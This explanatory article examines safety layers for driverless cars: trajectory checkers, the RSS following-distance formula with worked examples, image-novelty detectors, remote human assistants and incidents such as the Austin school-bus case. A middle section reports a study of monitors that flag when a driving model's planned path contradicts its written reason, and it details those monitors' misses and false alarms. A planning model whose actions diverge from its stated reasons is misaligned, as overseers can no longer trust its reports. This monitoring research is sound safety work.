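4. If the path fails, the checker vetoes it and the car switches to a fallback, such as another candidate path or braking in its own lane.
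5. The cycle starts again with the next plan, a fraction of a second later.

The checker has to reject an unsafe manoeuvre while the fallback can still prevent a crash. Once the car is beside the van with a lorry 20 metres ahead, it may be too late to avoid a crash by braking or steering, so the checker has to examine the whole manoeuvre before the car pulls out.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent layer in the car that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, and blocks any that would break a limit or risk a collision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, explained why a better model is not enough: "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate." In NVIDIA's two-stack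 design, the car can switch to a fallback plan if the end-to-end model's plan fails its checks.

Engineers have good reason to keep the checker simple, because a record without failures is stronger evidence of reliability when they understand the design. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that if nobody understands how a system works, *n* hours without a failure give it only about an even chance of another *n*. If engineers have analysed the design and are already 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same record makes another 10*n* hours without a failure likely. They can reach that confidence for a short conventional program, but not for a network with billions of parameters.

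Waymo calls its checker "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. Such a checker may catch problems that a short program would miss, but it is harder to prove correct.

A car's checker also needs the positions of other road users. A drone's checker can use conventional navigation equipment to keep the drone inside a permitted block of airspace, but a car usually relies on neural networks to find pedestrians and other vehicles. If those networks miss an oncoming lorry, the planner and the checker will both treat the lane as clear.

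Suppose the planner and the checker each fail once in 10,000 demands. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 100 million demands. But if one planner failure in ten comes from a perception error that also misleads the checker, they will fail together about once in 100,000, a thousand times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the two failure rates, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret.

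Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other", and never worked out where she was going. A checker that relied on the same forecasts would have had no path to test. A checker could instead draw a safety margin around every solid object without classifying it. This sounds more reliable, but they say that engineers would find its reliability difficult to demonstrate with current methods.

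### How much distance is enough?

The best-known limits for a checker come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. One rule gives the minimum distance at which one car can safely follow another:

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

- *d* is the minimum safe distance. If the result is negative, the rule sets it to zero.
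- *v* is the speed of the car behind, and *u* is the speed of the car in front.
- ρ is the response time of the car behind.
- *a* is the most that the car behind might accelerate during that time.
- *b* is the least braking that the car behind will then apply.
- *B* is the hardest braking that the car in front could manage.

*Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) describes the worst case behind the formula. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time (the first two terms), then brakes until it stops (the third term). The last term is the distance the front car covers before stopping. The safe distance is the difference between how far the two cars travel.

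Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph). The car behind has a response time of 0.5 seconds and could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared during it. It then brakes at 4, while the car in front brakes at 8:

*d* = 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² + 21.5²/8 − 20²/16 ≈ 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres

At that speed, 43 metres is a gap of about 2.2 seconds. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* compares the rule with the advice that new drivers should leave two to three seconds. If the gap falls below *d*, the car brakes until the distance is safe again.

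The result depends heavily on the assumed braking. The speeds, response time and acceleration are the same in every row of this table.

| Braking behind (m/s²) | Braking in front (m/s²) | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 62 m |
| 4 | 8 | 43 m |
| 6 | 8 | 24 m |
| 8 | 8 | 14 m |
| 4 | 10 | 48 m |
| 4 | 4 | 18 m |

A company that assumes strong brakes can let its cars follow closely, but they are no longer guaranteed to stop in time if the brakes or the road are worse than assumed. If it assumes weak brakes, its cars will leave long gaps, and other drivers will keep moving into them. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that allowing for the worst case can greatly restrict how a car drives, and that in some situations safety cannot be guaranteed at all. Conditions that change during braking are especially difficult. If the car behind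 reaches ice and can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of about 101 metres, so it would crash if it had left 43 metres, the correct gap for the road before the ice.

The formula can also miss some collisions, as *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* points out. It compares only where the cars stop, but if the car behind has better brakes, the cars can collide before then. In the example, suppose the car behind brakes at 8 and the one in front at 4. The formula gives a negative number, so the minimum distance is zero. But the front car starts slowing while the other is still accelerating, and the gap shrinks by about 2.4 metres before their speeds match, so cars that started a metre apart would collide.

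RSS allows a car to break some traffic rules. Its fifth rule, according to Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, requires a car to swerve into the next lane, even across a lane line, to avoid a sudden obstacle if it can do so without causing another crash. This rule covers the child who runs into the road but not the stalled van, because a car waiting behind the van is in no danger of hitting it.

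### Detecting unfamiliar input

A distance rule can fail if the list of objects it receives is wrong or incomplete. Some monitors therefore detect camera images that differ from the training data, because perception and planning errors are both more likely with such images.

SelfOracle, for example, trains an autoencoder to rebuild images of ordinary driving. The autoencoder should then rebuild familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. SelfOracle measures the difference between the original and rebuilt images, and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold.

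University of Virginia researchers tested two versions of SelfOracle for *Drive the Thoughts*, an August 2026 paper since revised. They trained both on about 126,000 simulator images and set the threshold so that roughly 5% of ordinary driving would trigger an alarm. They tested both on 100 plans that Alpamayo 1.5 had produced in simulation, nine of which people had judged unsafe. One version flagged three of the nine unsafe plans but also 16 of the 91 safe ones. The other flagged three safe plans and none of the unsafe ones.

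The researchers had adapted SelfOracle to a new simulator and regard it as a simple baseline, so better detectors may exist. The test also judged how well it detected danger, although SelfOracle measures only how unfamiliar a scene is. A planner can make a dangerous mistake on a familiar street or drive safely past an unfamiliar billboard. SelfOracle might rate an officer beside a van as familiar, because its training images contain many people and vans and only the meaning of the raised arm is unusual.

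Even the intended 5% false alarm rate would be too high for a monitor that could stop the car. At ten checks a second, it would produce 1,800 false alarms in an hour of ordinary driving, although many would come in clusters. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more of the scenes it was meant to catch.

### Checking a plan against its stated reason

The main subject of *Drive the Thoughts* is a monitor for models that write reasons. The reasons often have only a weak influence on the driving, but a plan that contradicts its stated reason may still be a useful warning. The monitor works as follows:

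1. It takes the model's sentence, such as "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane."
2. It measures the planned trajectory from the centre of the lane, using a detailed map.
3. A second AI model, the judge, scores how well the trajectory matches the sentence, from 1 (contradiction) to 5 (clear agreement).
4. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

Measuring from the lane avoids the problem that bends cause in other studies of these models. In the bin example, the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it, which matched the sentence's description of a move to the left. Because the road bent to the right, the planned path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading, which would seem to contradict the sentence if the path were measured from that heading.

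The researchers collected 150 pairs of reasons and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5. Human annotators rejected 50 of the reasons as unreliable, mostly because the reasons described something the images did not support. Reasons for changing lanes were especially unreliable, and only 16 of 42 were accepted. In 26 of the remaining 100 pairs, the trajectory did not match the stated reason.

With Claude Opus 5.5 as its judge, the monitor caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms on the 74 matching pairs. Its F₁ score, which combines the share of mismatches caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.82 out of 1. The same judge scored 0.61 when given only raw positions.

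The next table shows how well several monitors detected unsafe plans. The harder set contains 15 unsafe plans from hazardous or unusual scenes. The two-second rule flags any road user the car could reach within two seconds.

| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | False alarms on safe plans (of 91) | Flagged in the harder set (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, first version | 3 | 16 | 1 |
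| SelfOracle, second version | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Two-second rule | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| Reason monitor, Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| Reason monitor, Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 10 |

The reason monitor did best, but only seven of its 25 alarms with Claude Opus 5.5 were for unsafe plans. It also can't catch a dangerous plan that follows from a bad reason. In this test, people had removed the unreliable reasons beforehand, which nobody could do in a moving car.

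Speed is another obstacle. Jev 1.14, a model that outputs probabilities instead of text, took about 0.1 seconds per plan, fast enough to check nearly every one, but it gave many more false alarms. Another judge took 3.75 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 50 metres. Requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of one version's alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but it lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

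The researchers scored recorded plans and never let the monitor intervene, so they don't know whether it would make driving safer. The benchmark also contains no example of the manoeuvre needed at the stalled van, briefly leaving the lane to pass an obstacle, because Alpamayo rarely or never gave that as its decision.

### Where the car drives, and how it stops

A company can avoid some hazards by narrowing its cars' operational design domain, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways after they kept entering closed lanes. This works only for hazards tied to a type of road or weather, and companies want to widen their domains. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expands to 15 US cities and beyond, its cars keep encountering situations they have "no script to handle".

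When a car can't continue, it should reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. Stopping in the lane is quick but leaves the car in traffic, while pulling over takes longer because the car must find a suitable place. The truck developer Aurora says that if remote staff don't answer a request, its truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo and Zoox also say that their cars can pull over without a connection to staff.

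Pulling over can cause harm. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged her for several yards as it tried to pull over. The robotaxi should have stayed where it was, but to do so its software had to recognise that a person was under the car. Even a fallback such as pulling over can therefore depend on understanding the scene.

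### What remote staff do

A car can also send a person a request for advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) says that the company's staff respond to these requests but do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. The car can use or reject their advice. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and staff in the United States, or 250 for staff abroad.

Companies give their staff different powers, according to letters they sent to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026 and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on their answers.

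| Company | What remote staff can do |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve choices outside the car's pre-approved driving behaviour |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths. A special team can also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, though it had never done so outside training |
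| Tesla | Take control and drive at up to 10 mph |

Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars request help. All seven companies Markey questioned refused to say. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen and that the car itself resolves the vast majority before a person answers, but it gives no figures for either.

Staffing levels give only a rough upper limit on how often agents answer the cars' questions. In February, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which drove more than four million miles a week. That is roughly one hour of staff time for every 340 miles. If each answer took 30 seconds and agents did nothing else, they could give one about every three miles. The true rate must be lower, because agents have other tasks and need spare capacity, but it could be one answer in 10 miles or one in 1,000.

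### When the person gets it wrong

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport safety board, the car then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

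The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reasonably takes this as a reason to doubt companies' assurances that a car will ignore dangerous advice. The report also criticises Waymo for employing staff in the Philippines who need only a local driving licence, but this agent was in the United States. A signal delay of 150 milliseconds cannot easily explain the answer either, because the stop arms were still out when the car moved off.

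The car had already reached the right decision, and asking for help made the outcome worse. A better design might treat the answer as evidence to weigh, not as an instruction. Suppose the car puts the chance that the bus's signals are active at 90%, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still:

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

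These figures are invented, but a 16% chance of driving past children boarding a bus is a good reason to stay put and ask a second person.

### Whose decision is it when a person advises?

Waymo is right that its staff don't drive, since the car in Austin controlled its own steering, brakes and speed. But whether the car should pass the bus depended on whether the bus's signals were active, and a person made that judgement about context.

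At the stalled van, a car might check with a human agent whether the officer is waving it through. If the agent says yes and the car pulls out smoothly, it has shown that it can find a safe path, but not that it can interpret a wave. Staff at May Mobility can approve a choice outside the car's normal behaviour, so a passenger may credit the car with an exception that a person authorised. Since companies don't publish how often this happens, outsiders can't tell how many of a fleet's contextual decisions its software made alone.

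Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the car and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe *together*. This is the right standard for safety, because a child at a bus stop faces the same danger whether the car or the assistant made the mistake. It also keeps responsibility with the company, which designs the car's questions, trains the assistants who answer them and decides how much weight the car gives their answers. However, comparing the software with a human driver requires separating the software's contribution from the assistant's.

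Staff may also make the decisions that follow a crash. NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit the child in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The Cruise robotaxi lacked this kind of judgement about when to move after hitting someone.

### Safe distances in the wrong place

A car can satisfy all of these limits while doing something plainly wrong, which is their main weakness. Suppose a car drives between the cones into a closed freeway lane at 25 metres per second (56 mph), with the first worker standing a kilometre ahead. With the same braking and response time as before, the RSS formula requires a gap of about 101 metres from a stationary person. The car could travel about 900 metres through the closure without breaking the distance rule.

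A stationary car is even easier for a distance checker to approve, but it may be blocking an ambulance. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found such disruption was continuing. If a checker can only respond to uncertainty by braking, making it more cautious could worsen this problem.

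One response is to add traffic laws to the checker, as Waymo has done. A closed lane is then off limits even when empty, provided that the car recognises the closure. Waymo described its checker in August 2026, but its cars were still entering closed freeway lanes that autumn, so the checker evidently did not stop every trajectory into them.

Another approach is to give the planner a better understanding of the scene. Waymo's vision-language model can flag a burning vehicle beside a clear lane and help interpret an officer's hand signals at a collision. However, Waymo says that such models lack enough spatial awareness on their own, so they only supply "hints", and a hint about a closed lane helps only if the planner gives it enough weight.

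Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several layers of protection, as in a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if the others fail. In a car, a safety system with its own perception could correct the planner gently and early, leaving emergency braking as a rare last resort. This should reduce crashes and abrupt stops. The layers would not help the ambulance unless one of them could recognise that the car was in the way.

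Companies rely largely on people to keep driverless cars within safe limits. Waymo has a US-based team that works with emergency responders, though requests can pile up when many cars need help at once, as they did during the San Francisco power cut. California is also tightening its rules. Its Department of Motor Vehicles has proposed making companies report every driverless car that becomes immobilised, which would help show how often a supposedly safe stop obstructs the road. A California State Assembly briefing lists updated requirements for dealing with first responders and for remote operation.

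Engineers can also change the task so that simple limits are enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a shuttle bus that runs on its own track and so doesn't need sophisticated perception. Such a shuttle would seldom meet a stalled van or an officer directing traffic, but it couldn't take passengers to most addresses.
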